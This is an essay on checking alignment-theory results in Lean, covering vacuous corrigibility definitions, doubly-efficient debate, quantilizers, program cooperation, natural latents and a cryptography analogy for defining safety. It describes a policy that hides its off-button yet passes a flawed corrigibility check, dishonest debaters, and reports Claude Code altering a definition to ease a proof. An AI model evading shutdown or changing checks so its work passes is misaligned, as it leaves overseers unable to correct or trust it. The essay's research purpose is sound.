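Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem to be correct, but they rightly object to using the code as a substitute for refereeing the paper. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. I doubt this matters much in everyday work, because the result concerns the worst cases and authors can usually say what they meant. Comparing a given lemma with its Lean version may also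 become quick. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-6 about the lemma on derivatives, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes.

The distinction matters when people reuse part of an argument. Suppose a paper proves that an agent will accept correction and says one of its lemmas needs no assumption about the agent's beliefs. If the Lean version of that lemma adds such an assumption, the main theorem may still be right, but a researcher who borrows the lemma could apply it to an agent that doesn't satisfy the assumption.

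### Proofs that nobody has read

Neither a kernel nor a person who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs an overall idea of its proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results by how well people have digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has both a readable paper and a Lean version. The paper for a new Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns fluids with no outside force acting on them, has a clear strategy but needs rewriting. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean, apart from Alpöge's written versions, which Torres notes ran to more than 250,000 pages.

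An even starker case followed on December 6, when Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted, in *Resolutions*, 4.5 million lines of Lean from a person who wishes to remain anonymous. The code concerns resolution of singularities, which means replacing a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a closely related smooth one. It covers number systems where the problem had been especially hard. The code compiled after several days on their computer. They also posted summaries that a language model wrote from the code, but do not guarantee that the summaries are correct or match the code. Compiling the code answers one of Buzzard's questions. To answer the one about faithfulness, somebody has to find the main statements and read the definitions they depend on, but not the millions of lines of proof.

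An unread proof would be enough for an engineer who needs to know that a program meets its specification. It is less useful to a theorist trying to learn why some agents resist correction, because the explanation may be in the proof.

### A safety theorem that proves nothing

Anyone who tried to prove the false version of Fermat's theorem would have immediately found the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous.

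In alignment research, a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Suppose a researcher defines a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation, as corrigible if it switches off whenever someone has pressed a button. A small Lean model might look like this:

```lean
inductive Action
  | work
  | switchOff

structure State where
  time : Nat
  pressed : Bool

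def start : State := { time := 0, pressed := false }

def advance (s : State) (_ : Action) : State :=
  { s with time := s.time + 1 }

inductive Reachable (policy : State → Action) : State → Prop
  | initial : Reachable policy start
  | later (s : State) :
      Reachable policy s → Reachable policy (advance s (policy s))

def Corrigible (policy : State → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, Reachable policy s → s.pressed = true → policy s = Action.switchOff
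```

A state records the time and whether the button is down. The system starts at time 0 with the button up, and `advance` moves it to the next state. A state is reachable if the policy can get there from the start. The last definition is the property the researcher wanted, that the policy switches off in every reachable state where the button is down.

The mistake is in `advance`, which moves the clock forward and leaves the button as it was. The button starts up, so it stays up forever. Lean will therefore accept this:

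```lean
theorem never_pressed (policy : State → Action) (s : State)
    (h : Reachable policy s) : s.pressed = false := by
  induction h with
  | initial => rfl
  | later s _ ih => exact ih

theorem all_corrigible (policy : State → Action) : Corrigible policy := by
  intro s h hp
  simp [never_pressed policy s h] at hp
```

The second theorem is that every policy is corrigible, even one that ignores the button. It is vacuously true, just as "every student who scored 110% passed the course" is true if nobody scored 110%. The code compiles and contains no `sorry`. The theorem would pass Comparator's check against the challenge, and every independent checker would accept the proof. Someone who read only the definition of `Corrigible` would see nothing wrong either.

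A simple way to expose the error is to name a policy that ought to fail and try to prove that it does:

```lean
theorem always_work_fails : ¬ Corrigible (fun _ => Action.work) := by
  sorry
```

This policy keeps working whatever happens. Nobody can replace this `sorry` with a valid proof, because `all_corrigible` proves the opposite. Attempting the proof also exposes the flaw in the model, since the proof needs a reachable state with the button down and the model has none. The researcher can fix this by letting a person press the button at any step. `always_work_fails` then has a short proof, and `all_corrigible` can no longer be proved.

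A definition can pass this check and still be unsafe. Suppose the researcher later adds an action that hides the button so that nobody can press it. The definition still correctly rejects the policy that always works, but it now counts a policy that hides the button on its first move as corrigible, because that policy never reaches a state with the button down. The researcher could catch this by trying to prove a stronger lemma, that under every policy some reachable state has the button down. This lemma is false in the new model, and the policy that hides the button is a counterexample.

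## Which results in alignment theory are precise enough to check by machine?

Some results in alignment theory have already been formalized in Lean or another proof assistant. Others have exact definitions and ordinary written proofs, but nobody seems to have published a formal version. Many of the field's central claims have no exact statement, so a proof assistant cannot check them. The table sorts the best-known examples as of December 2026.

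| Result or claim | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Judging a long task by examining one disputed step | Lean proof, with simplifications |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | When preferences amount to maximizing expected utility | Isabelle and Lean proofs |
| Löb's theorem | What a formal system can prove about its own proofs | Proofs in several assistants |
| Program cooperation | Programs that read each other's code before playing a game | Lean proofs for particular programs |
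| Natural latents | Concepts that different minds can translate | Lean proof of one important theorem |
| Quantilizers | Limiting harm by optimizing less | Precise, no known formal proof |
| Logical induction | Probabilities for unproved mathematical claims | Precise, no known formal proof |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Acting well when every available hypothesis is wrong | Precise, no known formal proof |
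| Trained networks may pursue goals of their own | What training produces | No agreed exact statement |
| A given AI system is safe | What alignment research is for | No agreed exact statement |

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, a person could supervise systems more capable than any human. In their theoretical model the debaters had unlimited computing power, which left open whether an honest debater with realistic limits could keep up with a dishonest one.

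*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the honest debater a strategy that takes only modest computing power. The task is long and has written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with an instruction to leave out any study with clear flaws. A person could check every step of the review, but it would take far too long.

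Their model has a procedure with a fixed number of steps that ends in yes or no, and an "oracle" that stands for human judgement. People disagree, so the oracle answers each question yes with a certain probability. The Lean version names the three players Alice, Bob and Vera. Alice argues that the answer is yes, Bob argues that it is no, and Vera is the judge. The debate goes through the task in order:

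1. Alice gives a probability for the next step, such as a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. A random draw with that probability settles the step.
3. Bob accepts the step, and the debate moves on, or he objects.
4. If Bob objects, Vera puts that one question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share of raters who say yes is close enough to her probability, and otherwise Bob wins.
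5. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the answer.

The main theorem is that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the dishonest debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, while the honest one needs only somewhat more time than the task takes. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

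The theorem assumes that the task is stable. Otherwise, Alice could misstate every probability by an amount too small for Vera to detect, and over a million steps these errors could reverse the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume there is a number *K* such that shifting the oracle's probabilities by at most *ε* shifts the probability of the final answer by at most *Kε*. Vera needs a number of human judgements proportional to *K*², so the method saves work only when *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The constant of proportionality is also large, although theorists often pick such constants for convenience. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has Vera collect about 20 million judgements when Bob objects.

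The debaters must also predict human judgement very accurately, and the theorem counts whatever people would say as correct, so it offers no protection where people are reliably wrong. The theorem covers only tasks that a patient person could have checked step by step. On other tasks, a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw the honest one can't find in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed another protocol with this problem in mind in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies what a judge can verify with one AI system instead of two.

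Irving announced the Lean proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), on the day the 2023 paper came out. He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step", and he wrote the proof largely to learn Lean 4. In his code, a player's strategy can access the oracle only through queries, which lets Lean count them.

The project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists how the Lean theorem differs from the written one. The Lean proof confirms that the honest side wins with the required probability and counts each player's queries to the oracle. It does not count other computing time or memory, so it covers only part of the efficiency claims. Its random draws come from outside the debate, whereas in the paper Alice and Bob produce them together so that neither can control them. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger because it requires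 the task to be stable only for the input under debate. Its constants also differ from the paper's, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones.

### Two older theorems

Alignment theorists often model a capable AI system as an agent that maximizes expected utility, and the usual justification is a theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem has four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, and they do not jump when probabilities change slightly. Finally, if it prefers *A* to *B*, it prefers a coin flip between *A* and *C* to a coin flip between *B* and *C*. An agent meets these conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.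 Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) proved the theorem in Isabelle in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proved it in Lean 4.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A consistent system strong enough to express the sentence "if this claim is provable in this system, then it is true" can prove that sentence only for claims it can prove outright. This is a problem for an AI system that builds a successor and relies on the successor's proofs, because it may be unable to prove in general that those proofs are right.

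People have checked Löb's theorem by machine in several ways. *Löb's Theorem*, by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, formalizes a few versions in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) extended Paulson's Isabelle proof of a closely related theorem by Gödel, then looked for a less tedious route in Rocq, another proof assistant. The work is tedious because a proof is a list of formulas, but statements in ordinary arithmetic are only about numbers, so someone has to encode lists and formulas as numbers and then prove basic facts about the encoding inside arithmetic. In Lean, the logic library *Foundation* contains both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and a treatment of provability logic, whose central principle is Löb's theorem.

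### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. One strategy, which dates from the 1980s, is to cooperate only with exact copies of oneself, but then changing a single character in one program would end the cooperation.

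A more flexible program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof and defects. It is less obvious what two FairBots do, since each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Löb's theorem gives the answer:

1. Let *φ* be the claim that both FairBots cooperate.
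2. If *φ* has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *φ* is true.
3. The formal system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if *φ* is provable, then *φ* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves *φ*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version of the argument lets the programs search through proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so the theory also needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Keeping track of those lengths by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong.

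Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, built a Lean library with nine such programs. They proved by hand the outcome of all 45 pairings, including each program against itself. They then built an AI system that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and tries to produce a Lean proof of the outcome. It reproved 40 of the 45 results without help. They also used the library to find equilibria in the game of choosing which program to submit, where neither player would want to change their choice alone. Many of these equilibria lead to cooperation, though the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium.

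*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) extends the approach to programs that see only part of each other's code. It also finds pairings whose outcome nobody can yet determine, and traces all of them to one question about short proofs: whether a formal system can show, within a fixed budget, that a given false sentence has no proof within the same budget. Some programs act on their failure to find a proof, so to predict such a program, its opponent has to prove that the search will fail.

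Program cooperation was an obvious candidate for formalization because the players are programs that read each other's code, and programs are already formal objects. AI agents in practice are neural networks, which nobody can read in this way. *Lean-Verified Handshake* has the agents make binding commitments instead of reading code. It proves in Lean that committing to cooperate is never worse than committing to defect in a class of games where players want to cooperate as long as others do.

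### Natural latents

An AI system may predict the world as we do but use internal concepts that we can't translate, much as two people can agree on every prediction about the weather while explaining it with different concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when translation is guaranteed.

In their model, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a hidden variable in its own model. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

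- **Mediation:** once an agent knows the latent, either observation tells it nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas comes close. Two distant chunks of gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can find it by measuring either one. Once you know the temperature, the detailed motion of molecules in one chunk gives you no further information about the other.

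Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can always translate Bob's latent into hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from either observation. By mediation, the two observations are independent given Bob's latent, so the two copies she computes are too. But the copies are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

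In the other direction, Bob could use either observation as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the useful theorems allow small errors. They must also handle a looser, "stochastic" kind of latent. Suppose cold weather fogs your mirror and gives you goose pimples at about the same temperature. You can't work out the exact temperature from either sign, but once you have seen one, the other adds almost no information about it. You can read a simpler latent, "cold enough or not", off either sign. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* a proof that a stochastic latent always comes with a simple one that is nearly as good. Two readers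 then found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

A year later, Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a Lean proof made with AI. For two observations *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, it shows that some function *G* of the observations satisfies

*I*(*X*;*Y*|*G*) + *H*(*G*|*X*) + *H*(*G*|*Y*) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*;*Y*|*V*) + *I*(*V*;*X*|*Y*) + *I*(*V*;*Y*|*X*)]

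for every latent *V*. Here *H*(*G*|*X*) measures how uncertain *G* remains once *X* is known, and *I*(*X*;*Y*|*G*) measures how much *X* and *Y* still reveal about each other once *G* is known. The left side adds up the simple latent's failures of mediation and redundancy, and the bracket does the same for the loose one. Lorell's proof had *C* = 1771. Other contributors soon brought it below 7 in Lean, and a separate computer calculation showed that it must be more than 2.

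One reader had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand before the proof appeared. Connecting the proof to that statement and running Comparator meant nobody had to trust an AI system's account of what it had proved. A later extension to any number of observations shows why such care is worthwhile. Its author had read and approved the formal statement before noticing that it used a weaker form of redundancy than intended.

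### Quantilizers

Optimizing hard for an imperfect goal can lead an AI system to strange and harmful plans. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, introduced in 2016, optimize less aggressively. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as a prediction of what a human would do. It ranks the actions by utility and samples at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, so with *q* = 0.01 it picks from the best 1%.

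Write *B*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer, and *c*(*a*) for its cost, which is never negative. An action inside the top fraction keeps its base probability, divided by *q* so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action outside gets zero, and an action on the boundary keeps only part of its base probability before the division. In every case,

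*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*)/*q*.

Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *B*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a disaster with cost 1 once in 10,000 times, and no other costs, its expected cost is 0.0001. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. Even if the disastrous action has the highest utility, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 100 times, whereas a utility maximizer would take it every time.

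The designer doesn't need to know the cost function, because the bound holds for every cost function. Guaranteeing this requires keeping each action's probability at most *B*(*a*)/*q*, since a single action might carry all of the cost. Within that limit, the quantilizer gets the highest possible expected utility, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. The bound offers little protection if the base distribution is itself dangerous, and it weakens with repeated use. If a disaster takes two particular actions in a row, quantilizing each choice separately with *q* = 0.01 can make it up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

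A Lean statement of the bound could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def quantilizer {n : ℕ} (base : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (a : Fin n) : ℝ :=
  min (base a)
    (max 0 (q - ∑ b ∈ Finset.univ.filter (· < a), base b)) / q

theorem cost_bound {n : ℕ} (base cost : Fin n → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (hq : 0 < q) (hcost : ∀ a, 0 ≤ cost a) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer base q a * cost a ≤ (∑ a, base a * cost a) / q := by
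  sorry
```

`Fin n` is a list of *n* actions, ordered here from best to worst. The sum in the definition is the total probability of the better actions, so `q` minus that sum is how much of the top fraction remains. The `min` caps each action's share at its own base probability, which immediately gives the bound on *Q*(*a*).

Proving `cost_bound` should be easy for current AI systems. But the bound would also hold if someone mistakenly defined the quantilizer to give every action probability zero, as long as the base probabilities are never negative. Adding a lemma that the quantilizer's probabilities sum to 1 whenever the base probabilities do and *q* is at most 1 would rule out this mistake.

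### Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism

Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction, which uses a market in bets on mathematical claims, requires more definitions. A "deductive process" is a program that gradually lists proved claims. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every claim. A trader is an efficient program that decides what to buy and sell at those prices. Its possible gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of true and false that the claims listed so far do not rule out.

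Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that an unexploitable market exists works for any deductive process. It combines all the traders into one large trader with a budget for each. Every day, the market algorithm searches for prices at which this large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because each trader's trades must vary continuously with prices.

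The market behaves well because no trader can exploit it. For example, suppose a program quickly lists true statements whose proofs take far longer to find. The market's prices for those statements approach 1 as the list goes on, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying them. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes as a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns one probability to each event, and the standard guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses is true. That assumption is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world it lives in. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across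 the set.

For example, suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 40% and 70%. A bet that pays $1 on heads is worth at least 40 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth at least 30 cents. The agent prefers a guaranteed 45 cents to either bet. An agent with a single probability for heads would value at least one of the two bets at 50 cents or more.

A basic theorem of the field is that sets of beliefs and worst-case values carry the same information. Every suitable set assigns a worst-case value to each possible scheme of payoffs, and every assignment of values that obeys a short list of rules, such as that raising a payoff never lowers the value, comes from exactly one such set. Simpler rules for updating sets of distributions can make an agent abandon its own earlier plans, and Kosoy and Appel also found a way of updating these beliefs that prevents this.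 The full definitions use more general objects than sets of probabilities, and they changed their minds roughly three times over one technical choice, so anyone formalizing the theory would have to choose a version.

Theorems about when ideal agents seek power or resist shutdown are also exact enough to formalize.

### Claims with no exact statement

Hubinger and colleagues worry that training may produce a network with a goal of its own, but this worry is hard to state in Lean. Someone would first have to define what it means for a network to search for ways to reach a goal, and how to identify that goal from the network's billions of parameters. Several definitions are possible, and a theorem about one of them might have little bearing on the networks that worry people.

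Some ideas have been made only partly precise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem about debate covers a fixed task with a known number of steps. The pseudonymous lunatic at large, in *lunatic at large's shortform*, asks how two debaters could settle whether a submarine design will be watertight at a depth of one kilometer. A physics simulation would give the answer at a fine enough resolution, but the finest might take ten thousand years, and nobody knows in advance what is fine enough. The proposal is to have each debater name a resolution beyond which every simulation will support its side. If one names a centimeter and the other a millimeter, the judge uses the millimeter. Mathematically, the question is an endless computation that settles on the right answer at an unknown speed. The debaters' incentives still have to be worked out, so the proposal is not yet a conjecture, but it is much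 closer to one than the claim that debate helps people find the truth.

### What Lean could express in 2025 and what it can express now

In early 2025, alignment theorists lacked the definitions they needed to state many of their questions in Lean. In *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an undergraduate reported being unable to find probabilistic networks, which describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The pseudonymous writer lunatic at large found game theory almost completely absent from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

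Machine-checked proofs now cover game theory much better. By June 2026, *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, a library built on Mathlib, contained proofs that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and that players with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. It also covers multi-round games with hidden information, and influence diagrams, which are probabilistic networks with decisions and payoffs added. Its Nash equilibrium proof relies on a separate Lean package for Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which a formal proof of logical induction would also need.

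According to its documentation, the library lacks continuous probability distributions and algorithms for finding equilibria. It also includes only the easy direction of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, which is that a dictatorship satisfies Arrow's conditions. It lacks the famous direction, which is that no other voting rule satisfies them when there are at least three options.

Mathlib has no standard definition of an AI agent, but it has the parts needed to write one. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes the library's Markov kernels, which are functions that turn each input into a probability distribution over outputs. A policy is a kernel from what an agent has seen to what it does, and an environment is a kernel from what the agent does to what it sees next. Mathlib also contains a theorem that combines an infinite sequence of such steps into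 one distribution over whole histories. Mathlib's information theory was less complete in October 2025. Work on natural latents uses entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Mathlib had a definition of the divergence but few facts about it, and nobody had yet submitted a definition of entropy.

Computational complexity is still awkward to formalize. Mathlib defines Turing machines and what it means for one to compute a function in polynomial time. But the formal version of debate counts only oracle queries, and the work on program cooperation counts proof lengths, so neither needs a general theory of running time. Logical induction would be harder to handle this way because its definition covers every trader that runs in polynomial time.

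### A proposal to formalize the rest

On Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, a mathematician has proposed to formalize existing work in AI safety. The list of candidates includes quantilizers, logical induction, and the work of Wentworth and Kosoy. The mathematician would write all definitions, theorems and conjectures without AI, and AI systems would write most of the proofs. Each result would come with:

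- a short article in ordinary mathematical language, with only the definitions and statements;
- notes on any differences from the original source;
- a Lean file with the same statements, `sorry` in place of the proofs, and lemmas that test whether the definitions behave as they should;
- Lean files with the AI-written proofs, where these exist;
- settings for Comparator, so that anyone can check the proofs against the statements.

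A reader would only have to study the article and the first Lean file. The proposal's author argues for keeping AI away from the statements, having seen Claude Code change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The method works best when statements are much shorter than proofs, so it suits the natural latents theorem, whose statement fits on a line and whose proof was too ugly for Lorell to write out in prose. It saves less work on quantilizers, where the definition is about as hard to get right as the proof.

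The author might also test how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations, and set up bounties that pay out when Comparator accepts a proof. The author asked for at least $7,000, to cover two months, and at most $30,000, to cover six. The project's page showed no bids, so it had not received funding there. *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a separate proposal on the same site, would have AI systems do more of the work, by coming up with conjectures about the internal workings of neural networks as well as proving them in Lean.

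The mathematician's proposal concedes that theoretical AI safety has more trouble finding good definitions and conjectures than finding proofs. The field still has no good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

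## Does proof automation help with choosing the right definitions?

Alignment theorists have no agreed definitions of agency, corrigibility or safety. The mathematician who proposed to formalize their existing results thinks the hard part is turning philosophical questions into mathematical problems. In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes the same difficulty in the branch of the field that studies agents mathematically, where researchers are "still working out what mathematical objects are the right ones". They can prove theorems about utility maximizers or programs that read each other's code, but they don't agree that either is a good model of a powerful AI system.

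Lean can confirm that a definition is well formed, which is a low bar. A good definition has several other virtues:

- **It covers the clear cases.** A system that switches off whenever someone presses the button should count as corrigible.
- **It excludes the clear non-cases**, such as a system that hides the button.
- **It supports theorems.** People can use it to prove things they care about.
- **It survives reformulation.** Turing machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus look nothing alike, but they define the same computable functions.
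- **People can apply it.** They can build something that meets it, or find out whether an existing system does.

In the 1980s, cryptographers found a definition of secrecy with all of these virtues, and some of them now hope to do the same for AI safety.

### How cryptographers defined secrecy

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the receiver has published, but only the receiver has the secret key that decrypts it. The first schemes, such as RSA, used functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. People considered a scheme secure if an eavesdropper could not recover the original message from the encrypted one.

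Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, found two weaknesses in this idea. One concerned Michael Rabin's proof that decrypting messages in his scheme was as hard as factoring a large number. The proof assumes that the eavesdropper can decrypt a reasonable share of all possible numbers. English sentences correspond to a tiny share of them, so someone might be able to read every English message without being able to factor large numbers.

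The other weakness was that an eavesdropper might learn part of a message without recovering all of it. Leaking the suit of a hidden card ruins a card game played over the telephone, and an existing scheme for telephone poker did leak one bit about the cards. If the message is either "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper can even learn the whole message by encrypting both words with the public key and seeing which result matches the ciphertext.

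Goldwasser and Micali's definition, semantic security, compares two guessing games. In both, an adversary tries to guess a fact about a randomly chosen message, knowing how likely each message was to be chosen.

1. In one game, the adversary sees nothing, and the best strategy is to name the likeliest answer.
2. In the other, the adversary sees the encrypted message, and can choose which fact to guess after studying the public key.

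A scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the game with the encrypted message than in the game without it. For example, if a general orders an attack 70% of the time and a retreat 30% of the time, anyone can be right 70% of the time by always guessing attack. An efficient adversary who sees the encrypted order should not be able to do noticeably better.

Goldwasser and Micali did not have to list the facts worth protecting, because the definition covers every possible fact about the message. It also rules out any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, so they had to invent one that uses random choices. Here is a small example:

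1. The receiver picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. The receiver also publishes the number 6, chosen because neither 6 nor any number that differs from it by a multiple of 7 is a square, and the same is true for 11.
2. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77. The number 10 gives 100, which leaves 23.
3. To send a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 6. The number 10 now gives 600, which leaves 61.
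4. The receiver divides by 7. A square always leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4. Since 23 leaves 2, it stands for 0, and since 61 leaves 5, it stands for 1.

With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing the primes. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their scheme is secure if this problem is hard. Suppose an eavesdropper's program outputs "1" for 20% of the encryptions of the message 000 and for 80% of the encryptions of 111. Changing 000 into 111 one bit at a time, through 001 and 011, raises the rate by 60 percentage points over three steps, so at least one step raises it by 20 points or more. If we put a number of unknown kind in place of the bit that changes at that step, and encrypt the other bits as usual, the program's output is evidence about which kind the number is. Anyone who can break the encryption can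 therefore also tell the two kinds of number apart.

Strictly, this argument shows that nobody can efficiently find two messages whose encryptions an efficient program can tell apart. Goldwasser and Micali treated this as a second definition of security and proved that any scheme meeting it is semantically secure. The converse is also true, so the two definitions are equivalent.

The definition might have looked impossible to meet without a randomized scheme. It was also the main reason to accept such a scheme, which turns every bit into a huge number. With a 2,048-bit product, a one-kilobyte message would grow to two megabytes.

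Semantic security assumes an adversary who only listens, and cryptographers later wrote stronger definitions for attackers who tamper with messages. These definitions have remained useful. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that they already cover attacks by AI, because they cover every efficient attacker. AI instead threatens the assumptions that certain problems are hard. Anthropic, for example, has used AI to improve attacks on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. If AI found a fast way to solve Goldwasser and Micali's number problem, their scheme would no longer be secure, but people would still want encryption that meets their definition.

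### Could AI safety follow cryptography?

Shafi Goldwasser is now trying to repeat this success. She founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it. Its researchers plan to define safety objectives precisely, work out which are achievable under stated assumptions, and invent mechanisms that achieve them. They expect definitions and constructions to develop together, as in cryptography, and want AI agents to help throughout, including by stress-testing definitions. RESI has not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

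Copying semantic security directly would not work. Suppose an AI system counts as safe if nobody can tell from the state of the world whether it has acted. Like semantic security, this definition avoids listing everything that matters, but it rules out every system that does anything noticeable, such as curing a disease. Encryption can hide everything from an eavesdropper and still be useful because the receiver has a key. An AI system acts on a world that everyone shares, so a definition of safety has to distinguish its good effects from its bad ones.

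Quantilizers partly avoid this problem, since the limit on their expected cost holds for every cost function. But a quantilizer has to stay fairly close to a distribution of actions that people already consider safe.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a security game for AI systems in which an adversary may be able to inspect the model, tamper with its training data or change its prompts. A condition called *φ* determines whether a result is both helpful and harmless. The paper proves that designers can split *φ* into separate requirements and meet them with separate modules. It also proves that one common approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness.

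However, they leave *φ* unspecified, and say that correctness and usefulness have no algorithmic definition for a general-purpose system. For example, an assistant might correctly but uselessly tell a user that their next meeting is "the one which follows your current meeting". Semantic security doesn't have this gap, because its definition specifies exactly what the adversary must fail to do.

It is also less clear who the adversary is in alignment than in cryptography, where an eavesdropper is separate from the encryption scheme. Villa and colleagues similarly describe security as protection against malicious actors other than the model, and attribute safety failures to things the model cannot do. Many alignment researchers worry most about a capable model that pursues its own goals, and such a model fits neither description.

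Cryptography may also be an unusually favorable example. Altair compares the study of agents to the theory of computation, which Turing worked out before anyone had built a modern computer. A commenter objects that computation may have been exceptionally easy to formalize, and that people forget the intuitive ideas that never got a neat definition. Another replies that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the few conceptual successes, such as information theory, were valuable enough to justify the attempt. Both are right, but neither point shows whether "safe" can be defined as neatly as "computable" was.

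### How a counterexample changes a definition

Rabin's proof helped Goldwasser and Micali see what was wrong with the old idea of security, because they could check which messages the proof covered. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, argued that mathematics often grows in this way, as people propose guesses and improve them through criticism. In his dialogue, a teacher and pupils discuss polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The pupils notice that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

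The teacher offers a proof, which goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so we need to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time, working inwards from the boundary. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total again stays the same.
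4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

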